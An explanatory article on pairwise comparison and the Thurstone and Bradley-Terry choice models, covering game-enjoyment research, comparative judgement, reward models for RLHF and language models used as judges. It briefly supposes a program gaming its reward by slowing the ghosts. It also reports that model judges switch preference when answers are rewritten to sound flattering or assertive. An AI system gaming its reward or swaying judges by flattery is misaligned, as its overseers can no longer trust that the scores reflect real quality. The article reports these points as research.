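# Using pairwise comparisons to stand in for quantities that cannot be measured directly

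## Quantities without a definition, and the method of comparison

Pairwise comparison is a method for putting numbers on qualities that people can judge but cannot define or measure, such as the seriousness of a crime or the helpfulness of an answer. A researcher shows people two items at a time and asks which has more of the quality. A statistical model then gives each item a score, chosen so that the scores best predict the answers. Psychologists worked out the method in the 1920s. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists later uses in chess, wine tasting, university rankings, the choice of fonts, and the development of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

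The *target quantity* is what the researcher wants to know or increase but cannot measure directly. Enjoyment is a convenient first example, because game designers have to produce it but have no agreed definition of it.

### The designer's options

Suppose a designer wants a program to make Pac-Man more enjoyable while somebody plays it. The player steers a character through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding four ghosts, and the program can change how the ghosts hunt. The program needs a number that represents enjoyment so that it can try to increase it. To get that number, the designer can define enjoyment and compute it from the definition, find something measurable that rises and falls with it, or ask players.

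There are many conflicting theories of fun, several of which Yannakakis and Hallam review in *Capturing Player Enjoyment in Computer Games*. One theory derives fun from challenge, curiosity and fantasy. Another derives it from flow, a state of absorption in which nothing but the game matters, and a third equates it with mastering the game mentally. Some researchers hold that satisfaction comes from the right level of challenge, while others treat challenge and satisfaction as separate processes. None of these theories provides a number that a program could compute from a game in progress.

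Yannakakis and Hallam tried to supply one for Pac-Man. They reasoned that the game is interesting when the ghosts catch the player sometimes but not always, when they vary their hunting from one game to the next, and when they roam over the whole maze. Each criterion became a term in a formula. The term for challenge is

T = (1 − average time to catch the player ÷ longest time to catch the player)^0.5

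where both times refer to a series of games. If the ghosts need 100 steps on average and 400 at most, T is 0.87. If every game ends after almost exactly 100 steps, T drops towards zero, which suits a game that is too hard.

The same term shows how a definition can go wrong. If the ghosts catch the player after 100 steps in 49 games and after 1,000 steps in one, T is 0.94, although 49 of the 50 games were identical quick defeats. The exponent is also a matter of judgement (Yannakakis and Hallam chose 0.5 to favour challenging opponents over near-perfect killers), and the formula leaves out graphics, sound and controls. It still agreed with human opinion when they tested it, but they tested it by asking players. Yannakakis and Hallam also report that neural networks, programs whose internal numbers a computer adjusts until the output fits a set of examples, estimated satisfaction better than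 a hand-made formula once data on players' preferences were available.

Playing time is a misleading correlate of enjoyment in Pac-Man, because a long game can mean that the ghosts are too weak and a short one that they are too good. Bodily signals have a similar weakness. *How to Model and Augment Player Satisfaction*, a 2008 review by Yannakakis, describes experiments with children on interactive playgrounds, where the researchers had to separate the features of heart rate that went with fun from those that went with exercise. Researchers must first establish that a correlate tracks the target quantity, and because they have no instrument for that quantity, they have to check the correlate against what people report. Even a correlate that passes this check may stop tracking enjoyment once a program starts to increase it; for example, a program rewarded for long games could slow the ghosts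 down.

The remaining option is to ask people. Self-reports can be distorted by self-deception and poor memory, and *Ratings are Overrated!* (2015), a review of questionnaire methods, concedes that comparisons share these faults with ratings. But people can often recognise something they cannot define. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Nobody knows how to write the goal as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, but a person watching can tell a better attempt from a worse one. The form of the question also matters. Yannakakis favours asking "which of these two games was more fun to play?", arguing that it assumes little about what each person means by fun and allows a fair comparison between different people's answers.

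### Three steps

The method, in all its versions, runs as follows.

1. People see or try two items and say which has more of the target quantity.
2. A researcher fits a choice model, a formula that turns the scores of two items into the probability that people choose each of them, and so obtains a score for every item.
3. A person or a program acts on the scores, by picking the item with the highest one or by changing something so that the predicted score rises.

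Suppose the designer has three versions of the game, with slow, medium and fast ghosts. Of 100 players who try the slow and medium versions, 75 find the medium one more fun. Of another 100 who try the medium and fast versions, 60 choose the medium one. The Bradley-Terry model, the most common choice model, fits these answers with scores of 0 for slow, 0.69 for fast and 1.10 for medium. It also predicts that about 67 in 100 players would prefer fast to slow, a pair that no player has compared. If the designer runs that comparison, a result near 67 would give her a reason to trust the scores, while a result of 40 would mean that something in the model is wrong. Once satisfied, she can release the medium version or let the program adjust the ghosts towards whatever speed has the highest predicted score.

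Neither she nor any player had to define fun, and her result is correspondingly modest. Yannakakis warns against reading such values as approximations of a mental state and calls them "numerical correlates" of the preferences people express.

She has also assumed that the judges share a sense of "more". If half the players take fun to mean excitement and the other half take it to mean relaxation, the scores describe a mixture that may fit nobody. *The Measurement of Social Attitudes*, an address published in 1931, describes a test of this assumption by Louis Thurstone, the psychologist who gave the method its first mathematical form. He had several hundred students consider every pair in a list of twenty nationalities and ethnic groups and underline the one they would rather associate with. He then handed out 1,500 forms with five different wordings, so that some students chose a neighbour,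 for instance, and others a fellow student. The twenty groups came out in the same order each time, which Thurstone took as proof that one general like or dislike lay behind all five questions. This is decent evidence that a shared sense of "more" can survive a change of wording, but all five questions concerned social closeness, and he was sure that a question about intelligence would have given different scores. He also pointed out that the scores described the students as much as the nationalities, and that Italian or Russian students would have produced different ones.

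The method also assumes that one number per item can summarise the choices, and this assumption can be tested against the data. Twenty items make 190 pairs, so Thurstone's twenty scores had to reproduce 190 observed proportions within the expected error. The test can fail, for example when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no three numbers fit those preferences.

Passing the test leaves some doubts about measuring preferences. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) list the idea that all preferences can be quantified among the field's assumptions. They point to a minority of economists who think preferences are prohibitively hard to measure, because people have preferences about their own preferences and about other people's. A good fit shows that the scores summarise these people's answers to this question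 about these items, but it does not show that the answers express something stable that the people would stand by.

### What the numbers mean

How much one can conclude from a score depends on the kind of scale it belongs to. The psychologist S. S. Stevens published the usual classification of scales in *Science* in 1946, according to *Attribute Measurement Scales*, a Penn State geography course text. The lowest of its four levels, and the least relevant here, is the nominal scale, on which numbers serve only as names, like those on players' shirts.

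On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* gives street numbers as an example: number 40 is further along the street than number 20, but you cannot work out how much further from the numbers alone. On an interval scale, differences can also be compared. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10, because zero Celsius is only the point at which water freezes. A ratio scale has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Length and temperature in kelvin are both measured on ratio scales. In kelvin, the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is a rise from about 283 to 293, or less than 4 per cent.

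Statisticians have argued over this scheme since Stevens proposed it. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its users ignore the early criticisms and later developments in data analysis. The scheme is still useful for guarding against reading too much into comparisons.

A single comparison is ordinal. *Ratings are Overrated!* argues that a rating from 1 to 7 is ordinal too, since the step from "moderately" to "fairly" need not equal the step from "fairly" to "extremely". Fitted scores form an interval scale if the choice model is right. In the invented example, medium leads fast by 0.41 and fast leads slow by 0.69, and these differences are meaningful because each corresponds to a proportion of players. The zero point is arbitrary, since adding 10 to all three scores would leave every prediction the same. The designer therefore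 cannot say that the medium version is 1.6 times as enjoyable as the fast one, or that anybody enjoyed any of them, because three tedious versions could have produced the same scores. Thurstone acknowledged that his method gave distances between items without a natural zero. Christiano and colleagues had the same problem when they fitted scores with a neural network, and they shifted the scores to an average of zero because the comparisons did not determine their position.

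### Policy, reward and reinforcement learning

With only three versions of a game, we can use the scores by picking the version with the highest one. A program choosing among millions of possible moves or sentences needs a method for finding good ones, and a common method is reinforcement learning. Three terms come up often in reinforcement learning.

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose what to do in each situation. For a ghost in Pac-Man, the situation includes the maze and the player's position, and the policy selects a direction. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far, and the policy selects the next words. If a policy involves chance, it sets a probability for each option.

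A *reward* is a number that the system receives after acting, with higher numbers for better results. In chess, a programmer might give 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Training relies only on the reward, so anything the programmer leaves out of it doesn't affect what the system learns.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error to collect more reward. The system tries actions without being shown the correct ones, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Because an action can lead to reward much later, the objective is the total reward over time.

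The rules of chess determine who has won, so a system learning to play can be rewarded for winning. No such rules determine whether something is enjoyable or helpful. A person could in principle score every action by hand, but Christiano and colleagues note that such systems may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so this would take far too much human time. They instead asked people to compare a small sample, covering less than 1 per cent of the system's interactions with its environment, and used the fitted score as the reward everywhere else. A model that supplies the reward in this way is called a *reward model*.

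### Origins

The German psychologist Gustav Fechner, a pioneer in measuring sensation, extended his experiments to taste. Smith and Tinio, editors of a volume on the psychology of aesthetics, date this work to 1876. He asked people to choose the most pleasing of several rectangles, and the favourite had sides in the ratio 34 to 21, close to the golden ratio. *The rise of golden numberism* (2026) points out that later accounts have often misreported the experiment and that Fechner's own conclusion concerned a range of rectangles. In 1927 Thurstone published his law of comparative judgment, which turns proportions of choices into distances on a scale. He had grown tired of asking which of two cylinders was heavier and wanted to ask which of two pictures people liked better. In 1928 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised a model for rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered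 it in 1952, and it now bears their names. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, describes the field as mostly dormant between 1928 and 1952. Economists separately came to infer utility, a number for how much a person values an outcome, from the person's choices. Lambert and colleagues place the first quantitative treatment of such ideas in Frank Ramsey's *Truth and Probability*, which they date to 1931. Games researchers took up comparisons in the 2000s, and Yannakakis and Hallam (2009), in *Real-time game adaptation for optimizing player satisfaction*, presented a physical game that adjusts itself using a model of players' reported preferences. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, building on smaller experiments by others, trained policies for video games and simulated robots on a reward model, and cited Bradley and Terry's paper for the formula. Developers of language models then adopted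 the approach as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with making the success of ChatGPT possible and now counts it as one of several stages in turning a raw language model into a usable one.

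## Asking the question: how comparisons are collected

A researcher who collects comparisons has to decide which attribute to ask about, which answers to allow, which pairs to show and in what order, and who judges them. She also has to decide whether to ask for comparisons at all. Most researchers use ratings instead. *Ratings are Overrated!* surveyed the papers accepted in 2014 at the leading conference on human-computer interaction. Most used some quantitative assessment, and more than 80 per cent of those relied on rating questionnaires.

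### The attribute

Game publishers often ask their researchers for a "fun score", one number for a whole game. John Hopson, in *Why I hate fun*, argues from more than 15 years of testing games that this number is little use. The team can't tell from a low score what to fix, because the players may have been confused, bored or stuck. Players also like to please their hosts, especially after walking through a studio lobby full of awards, and Hopson thinks this politeness distorts answers to a vague overall question more than answers to a specific one. He would rather ask about one mission, or the fight at the end of it, because people criticise a part more readily than the whole. Games User Research's *Find the fun* recommends that the team first define the emotions it wants to produce, then ask about those.

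Hopson criticises averaged ratings for being too coarse, but the same criticism applies to comparisons. If 70 of 100 players find version A more fun than version B, the designer knows which to keep but not why players prefer it. Comparisons are less distorted by politeness, because a player who adds two points to everything out of courtesy adds them to both versions, and the extra points cancel. This works only if both versions get the same benefit, though, and *Find the fun* warns that players tend to favour whichever game is closer to completion, which may not be the better one once both are finished.

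### The answers on offer

In *Rating vs. Preference*, Yannakakis and Hallam used two question formats. In two-alternative forced choice (2-AFC), they asked "which one of the two games was more fun?" and accepted only "first" or "second". Four-alternative forced choice (4-AFC) also lets players answer that both games were equally fun or that neither was fun.

Under 2-AFC, a player who found both games dull still has to pick one, and her answer looks just like that of a player who loved one game and hated the other. If many players are indifferent, their choices may split evenly, but so would the choices of two camps with strong and opposite tastes. The four-alternative form separates these cases. It also distinguishes two equally good games from two equally dull ones, so a designer who received many "neither" answers would know that both versions had failed.

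The extra answers reduce the usable data. Yannakakis and Hallam calculated their statistics from clear preferences only, so every tie made their sample smaller. Judges may also choose a tie to avoid a hard decision, although people can apply a format with ties fairly consistently. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators judged 100 pairs using four labels, two of them ties. They all chose the same label for 70 pairs and each chose a different one for only 5. However, they followed a fixed protocol with four criteria, and no such protocol exists for judging fun.

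Even the four-alternative form does not record how strong a preference is. A judge who barely prefers A gives the same answer as one who strongly prefers it. 2-AFC also does not record whether either item is good, and fitting a model does not recover that information.

### Which pairs to show

A set of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so judging every pair once takes 45 comparisons for 10 items, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000. *Scale Separation Reliability* reports that education researchers have considered the method inefficient since its early days in their field, and quotes a complaint about the monotony of the judges' task.

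A researcher can leave out most pairs, provided that the remaining ones connect all the items. If nobody compares a puzzle game with a racing game, the data cannot place the two groups on one scale. A single pair linking the groups is enough in principle but works badly, because the groups' relative position then depends entirely on that pair. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, derived a bound on the total squared error of the scores. With a fixed number of comparisons, the bound grows with the cube of the number of items if one pair joins two separate groups, but only with the square if the researcher compares every pair. It also grows with the square if each item is compared with only a few others, so long as those partners are well spread over the whole set. With ten partners per item, 100 items require 500 distinct pairs, compared with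 4,950 for every possible pair.

Similar numbers seem to work in education, where researchers have teachers compare pieces of students' work and call the method *comparative judgement*. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and found that ten comparisons per piece were generally enough. For 100 essays, this means 500 comparisons if each one counts towards both of its essays, or 1,000 if it counts towards only one.

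Adaptive selection uses the answers so far to choose the next pair. Suppose a teacher has already ranked 63 essays and wants to place another. If she compares it with the middle essay, then with the middle essay of the half it belongs in, and so on, she needs six comparisons instead of 63. Judges make mistakes, so practical systems are less rigid, but they also favor pairs whose result is hard to predict, because those results are more informative. Comparing two similar essays therefore reveals more than comparing the best with the worst. Christiano and colleagues also chose pairs adaptively, asking people about those for which their fitted models' predictions differed most.

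Adaptive selection led to a long dispute in essay marking. *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* notes repeated claims that it gives very high reliability, often higher than conventional marking gives. The usual measure, scale separation reliability, is the share of the variance in the fitted scores that does not come from estimation error. If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared error is 0.8, reliability is (4 − 0.8)/4, or 0.8.

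Adaptive selection can raise reliability without improving the scores. If all the essays are equally good and the judges are guessing, a few essays will still win every comparison in the first several rounds by luck. Random pairing would match these essays with average opponents, but adaptive pairing matches them with other lucky winners. The model gives extra credit for beating opponents with high scores, which spreads the scores further apart. In the numerical example, a score variance of 8 with the same estimated error would push reliability up to 0.9.

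*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* reports that Bramley, an assessment researcher, concluded from simulations that adaptivity had inflated the published reliability figures, and that the software's developers then produced a remedy. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) argues that the existing corrections are inadequate and that the bias may also change the order of the items. It reports that one company, Digital Assess, made its selection less adaptive and that No More Marking, the largest platform, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. Assessors use reliability to decide how many comparisons to collect, so an inflated figure can lead them to stop too early. Kinnear and colleagues recommend raising the required scale separation reliability from the current standard of 0.7 to 0.8.

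### The order of presentation

When somebody plays two games in a row, the second benefits because the player has had practice and remembers it better, but it may suffer because the player is tired. A tendency to favour the first item is called a *primacy effect*, and favouring the second is a *recency effect*. The usual remedy is to present each pair in both orders, so that a constant bias towards the second game helps each game equally and cancels in the totals. The bias still makes individual answers less informative.

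Presenting both orders also lets the researcher measure the bias. Yannakakis and Hallam had each participant play the same two versions in both orders and counted the cases in which the person preferred whichever game came first both times (K) or whichever came second both times (J). Both results are contradictions, because the person's favourite changed with the order. With N cases, (K − J)/N shows the direction of the bias, with negative values for recency, and (K + J)/N is the share of contradictions. People who guessed would contradict themselves about half the time.

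Language models, which now often stand in for human judges, also have position biases. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, therefore showed the model every pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and combined the results. They excluded OpenAI's GPT models partly because these models had pronounced position bias and the researchers could not access the internal probabilities needed to correct for it.

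### The judges

Only the player knows whether she had fun, so she is the obvious judge of enjoyment. Other attributes require judges with relevant knowledge. Shah and colleagues recruited workers from any country for most of their experiments, but only from the United States for one about distances between American cities. For matters of taste, the researcher also needs judges who resemble the people she wants to please, and many answers from one enthusiast cannot replace answers from a varied group.

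A language model can judge the same pair many times at little cost. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) did this with two OpenAI models on 29 tasks, with 50 comparisons and 50 separate ratings for each question, to see how often a judge gave the same verdict on identical material. The models often picked a winner even when their own average ratings showed little evidence of a difference in quality. Repetition can reveal that kind of instability, but it still gives only one judge's opinion, and people might reject even a stable verdict.

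### The case against ratings

People use rating scales differently. Suppose Anna never gives more than 7 out of 10 and Ben never gives less than 7. If Anna rates version A at 7 and Ben rates version B at 8, version B comes out ahead, although Anna may have had the better time. If each of them plays both versions and names a favourite, these habits no longer matter. Ratings are also only ordinal, so the average of a 3 and a 5 need not mean the same as two 4s. *Ratings are Overrated!* cites evidence that people rate later items in a series higher, and suggests that right-handed people may favour the right-hand side of the scale.

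*Rating vs. Preference* tested some of these claims by collecting both kinds of answer from the same people. In the first study, 76 children aged 8 to 10 played 90-second versions of Bug-Smasher, a physical game on interactive floor tiles. They rated how fun each version was on a drawing of a thermometer marked from 0 to 10, and answered the 2-AFC question after each pair. In the second study, 36 adults played eight versions of a screen game called Maze-Ball, which differed in how the camera moved. They reported fun, challenge, frustration, anxiety, boredom, excitement and relaxation, first on a five-point scale and then in the 4-AFC format.

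The two kinds of answer mostly agreed. Yannakakis and Hallam measured agreement as the number of matching pairs minus the number of mismatched pairs, divided by the total, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance. The children's answers scored 0.857 on the 70 pairs with unequal ratings, which means 65 pairs matched and 5 (7 per cent) did not. The paper gives the mismatch rate as 16.6 per cent, which does not follow from its own formula. In another 35 pairs, a third of the total, the child gave both games the same rating but still had to choose one as more fun. Some of those choices may reflect differences too fine for the thermometer, and others may be guesses. In Maze-Ball, agreement ranged from 0.925 for fun to 0.619 for anxiety.

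Order affected the children's ratings more clearly than their choices. The bias was −0.38 for ratings, a significant tendency to rate the second game higher, and −0.10 for choices, which could easily be chance. When the order of play changed, the children contradicted themselves in 48 per cent of cases when rating and 34 per cent when choosing. In Maze-Ball, order had a significant effect on the ratings of four of the seven states and on none of the choices.

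This evidence for comparisons is weaker than it looks. When all seven Maze-Ball states were pooled, neither format showed a significant order effect, and people contradicted themselves slightly less often when rating (31 per cent) than when choosing (35 per cent). Finding a significant effect in one format but not the other also does not prove that the formats differ, particularly with so few participants. Everybody rated the games before comparing them, so thinking about the ratings may have improved the comparisons.

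### Using ratings as ranks

A researcher who already has ratings can avoid some of their faults by keeping only their order. If Anna gave one game a 4 and another a 6, the researcher records that she preferred the second, and never compares Anna's numbers with Ben's. Martínez, Yannakakis and Hallam, in *Don’t Classify Ratings of Affect; Rank them!*, tested this against the common practice of sorting ratings into classes such as "high" and "low". They trained neural networks on both versions of the data and checked how well the outputs reproduced the order of ratings held out from training. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for an unrelated one.

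The first dataset had 200 invented items rated by 20 simulated people, each with a different personal bias. Most of the networks trained on ranks reached values of up to 0.9, while those trained on classes passed 0.8 only when the boundary between "high" and "low" lay near the middle of the scale. On the Maze-Ball data, with measurements of heart rate, skin conductance and play as inputs, most of the rank versions gave values above 0.3 for fun and frustration. The class versions did worse, and their results depended heavily on where the boundary lay. Both methods failed on the third dataset, which had 739 one-second clips of speech with ratings of emotion.

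These results support treating ratings as ranks rather than sorting them into classes. Martínez and colleagues left out regression, which predicts the ratings as numbers, because they considered it unsound in principle, so their study cannot show that ranks work better than regression. All three datasets began as ratings, so the further conclusion that researchers should collect ranks directly is, as they present it, an assumption.

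### When numbers beat comparisons

Shah and colleagues showed that when people give numerical answers, the comparisons derived from them can be less accurate than comparisons collected directly. Numbers can always be put in order, while comparisons can't be turned back into numbers, but asking for numbers loses nothing only if they are as accurate as the comparisons would have been. The researchers ran seven experiments with 100 online workers each, randomly assigning each worker either to give numerical answers or to say which of two items had the larger value. They then put the numerical answers in order and counted the mistakes. For product taglines and the relevance of search results, which have no correct answers, they counted disagreements between workers instead.

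| Task in the experiments of Shah and colleagues | Error, comparing | Error, giving numbers | Median time, comparing | Median time, giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
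| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Workers who compared items made fewer errors and finished sooner in every task. But the reduction in errors ranged from 29 percentage points for distances to 2 for taglines, and it was modest for both taglines and relevance, the two tasks most like judging enjoyment.

Each comparison carries less information than a number, so lower error per answer does not guarantee better final estimates. Shah and colleagues therefore asked which method gives better estimates from the same number of answers. If people's numbers vary around the true values with variance σ², and n answers cover d items equally, the best achievable average squared error is dσ²/n. Under the Thurstone model, the error from comparisons also scales with d/n, multiplied by a factor that depends on how widely the true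 values are spread relative to the noise. The better method therefore depends on how noisy each kind of answer is, not on the number of answers or items. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) states the same rule. The theory gives only a rough idea of the noise level at which the better method changes, because the upper bound that Shah and colleagues proved for the comparison error is at least 400,000 times the lower bound.

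For three tasks with known answers, Shah and colleagues repeatedly drew five workers from each group and estimated the true values. Comparing roughly halved the squared error for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and did somewhat better for piano notes. For spelling mistakes, where the two error rates had been close, numbers did slightly better (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference was far smaller than the variation between draws. Comparisons still gave the better order in all three tasks. Shah and colleagues suggest trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing. That is good advice for counting spelling mistakes, but it can't be followed when measuring how enjoyable games are, because nobody knows the true values.

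### Recent evidence from people and language models

Human judges again did better with comparisons in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026). When judging how well captions described pictures, they worked faster and agreed more when comparing than when rating. Results for language models are mixed. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes earlier work in which models ranked documents by relevance to a query. Comparing two documents at a time beat judging them one at a time by more than 10 per cent on average.

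Tripathi and colleagues found a serious weakness in pairwise comparisons judged by language models. They took pairs of chatbot answers and recorded which answer in each pair the judge preferred. They then told another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the facts. The judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35 per cent of comparisons. When the judge rated each answer separately from 1 to 7, the preference implied by the ratings switched in only 9 per cent.

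A judge that gives nearly everything the same rating would also switch rarely, so part of this stability could be insensitivity. On pairs designed to follow their instructions equally well, the judges gave identical ratings 85 to 93 per cent of the time. They declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent of comparisons, although they had that option. But Tripathi and colleagues also tested answers that broke one, two or all three of their formatting instructions, which a program could check. With neutral wording, both methods usually identified the better answer. When the worse answer sounded assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, while ratings remained accurate. This is good evidence that the ratings reflected quality, at least for formatting. The judges were four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, all now well behind the best systems, and the size of the effect may differ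 in newer models.

The findings are compatible if putting two items side by side makes every difference between them more noticeable. That helps when the items differ in the attribute the judge is asked about, as with a good and a bad caption. When they are nearly equal in that attribute, the judge still sees differences in tone or length and may choose based on those. Tripathi and colleagues therefore recommend ratings for instruction-following and correctness, where many answers may be equally good.

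## Turning choices into scores

The comparisons produce a table showing how often each item beat each of the others. To turn this table into one score per item, researchers need a choice model, and most use either the Thurstone or the Bradley-Terry model. The two make different assumptions about how people choose, but Hamilton and colleagues note that they usually fit the data very similarly.

### Thurstone's varying impressions

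A person who compares the same two handwriting samples twice may answer differently each time. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from this inconsistency. It assumes that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone considers it. The impressions vary around a typical value, which is the item's score, and the judge picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. The lower-scoring item wins often when the two scores are close and almost never when they are far apart, so the proportion of wins shows the size of the gap.

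Thurstone called the standard deviation of an item's impressions its *discriminal dispersion*. Let S1 and S2 be the scores of two items, σ1 and σ2 their dispersions, and r the correlation between the two impressions in the same judgement. If both impressions follow normal distributions, their difference does too, with mean S1 − S2 and standard deviation √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2). Item 1 wins whenever the difference is positive. This gives the general law:

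S1 − S2 = x × √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2)

Here x is the normal deviate of the proportion of wins, which is the point on a standard normal curve with that proportion of the area to its left. It is 0 for 50 per cent and 0.61 for 73 per cent.

The law is unsolvable in this form because each new pair adds an unknown correlation along with its observed proportion. Thurstone described five cases, each with stronger assumptions than the one before.

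- Case I has a single judge who compares every pair many times, and assumes the same correlation for all pairs. It needs at least five items, which supply ten proportions for nine unknowns.
- Case II replaces the single judge with a group whose members judge each pair once. It assumes that the group's impressions of an item follow a normal distribution, which Thurstone thought safe unless prejudices for or against some feature split the group.
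- Case III sets the correlation to zero.
- Case IV assumes that the dispersions differ only slightly, which makes the equation linear and much easier to solve by hand.
- Case V assumes that all the dispersions are equal.

With equal dispersions as the unit and no correlation, the square root becomes √2, and the law shrinks to

S1 − S2 = 1.414 × x

The educational psychologist Edward Thorndike had already scaled handwriting and children's drawings this way without stating the theory behind it.

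Case V can mislead if its assumptions are false. Suppose one game level is a full unit better than another. If both have a dispersion of 1, the better level wins 76 per cent of the time. If players' impressions of the better level vary three times as much, it wins only 62 per cent of the time, and Case V underestimates the gap as 0.45. Correlation can make Case V overestimate the gap. Two nearly identical levels will tend to please or bore the same player together, so a small difference between them decides most comparisons. If both dispersions are 1 and the correlation is 0.9, a level that is 0.5 units better wins 87 per cent of the time, and Case V estimates the gap as 1.58.

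Thurstone recommended Case V only for coarse scaling and warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* explains when the assumption is plausible. The cylinders in a weight-lifting experiment are probably all equally ambiguous, because they look alike and careful experimenters keep them at the same temperature. Pieces of English composition probably differ in ambiguity, and games presumably do too.

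For a single judge, Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing of items that makes the judge's impressions of each item normally distributed. He treated the normal distribution as part of this definition, not as a fact about the mind. He then looked for a contradiction, since a spacing worked out from one item's impressions should also make the impressions of neighbouring items normal. *A Mental Unit of Measurement* adds that a researcher who finds the normal distribution incorrect can try other shapes in the same way.

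### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Two items with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73 per cent, a lead of 2 to 88 per cent and a lead of 3 to 95 per cent. The formula is easier to understand through odds. An item that wins 75 of 100 comparisons has odds of 75 to 25, or 3 to 1. Under this model, the natural logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*, equals the difference in scores. Many papers use *strengths* instead of scores, where an item's strength is π = exp(s) and the odds of A over B are πA to πB. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes a passage in which Bradley and Terry advise using the logarithms for any statement about differences.

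The model assumes that odds multiply. If A's odds against B are 2.7 to 1, and B's odds against C are also 2.7 to 1, then A's odds against C must be 2.7 × 2.7, or about 7.3 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues present an argument for this by Jech, who imagined comparing A with C only through B. A wins if A beats B and B beats C, C wins if both results go the other way, and any other outcome is undecided. If each favourite has a 73 per cent chance, A wins 53 per cent of the time and C wins 7 per cent, which also gives odds of 7.3 to 1. Jech claimed that this was the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament. Hamilton and colleagues rightly call that claim "a little bold", since people's enjoyment need not follow the rule.

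The formula also follows from the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Under this axiom, the relative chance of choosing one item over another does not depend on what else is available. If people choose tea twice as often as coffee from a menu of ten drinks, they should choose it twice as often when only tea and coffee remain. If the axiom holds, each item has a strength, and people choose items in proportion to their strengths. For two items, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

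*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known counterexample to the axiom, the red bus–blue bus problem. Suppose travellers split evenly between a car and a red bus, and a bus company then adds an otherwise identical blue bus. The axiom requires equal shares for all three, so the car's share drops from a half to a third. In reality, the two buses would split the bus passengers and the car would keep its half. The axiom fails for similar items for much the same reason that Case V fails for correlated impressions.

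The Bradley-Terry model also follows from Thurstone's idea if the impressions have a different distribution. Economists call these *random utility* models. A person perceives each item's value as its score plus independent random noise, and picks the item with the highest perceived value. Normal noise of equal size gives Case V, while noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, gives Bradley-Terry because the difference between two such noises follows the logistic curve.

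Hamilton and colleagues give a psychological explanation for each kind of noise, crediting Thompson and Singh. An impression formed from many small stimuli will be roughly normally distributed if it equals their average, and usually roughly Gumbel-distributed if it equals the strongest of them. A player who judges a level by the whole experience would therefore fit Thurstone's model, while one who remembers only the best moment would fit Bradley and Terry's. The two models' curves are so similar that we could hardly distinguish these players by their choices alone.

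In their simple forms, both models assume that all impressions are equally noisy. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) drops this assumption for answers written by chatbots. It fits a distribution of possible ratings to each answer, which can be wide when the answer is hard to judge or have two peaks when judges disagree. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every distribution is a Gumbel curve of the same shape.

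Zermelo had arrived at the same formula to score chess tournaments in which some pairs of players met more often than others. Counting wins would have favoured players with weak opponents. David and Edwards (2001) report in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes* that statisticians overlooked his paper until the mathematicians John Moon and Leo Moser drew attention to it in the mid-1960s.

### A worked example

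Suppose players compare three levels of a game, A, B and C, with 100 comparisons for each pair. They choose A over B 73 times, B over C 73 times, and A over C 88 times. The table gives the score gap for each count under both models.

| Pair | Wins for the first level | Bradley-Terry gap (log-odds) | Thurstone Case V gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 73 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| B and C | 73 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
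| A and C | 88 | 1.99 | 1.66 |

Under Bradley-Terry, the gaps are about 1, 1 and 2, so scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C reproduce all three counts. The Case V gaps are smaller only because the two models use different units.

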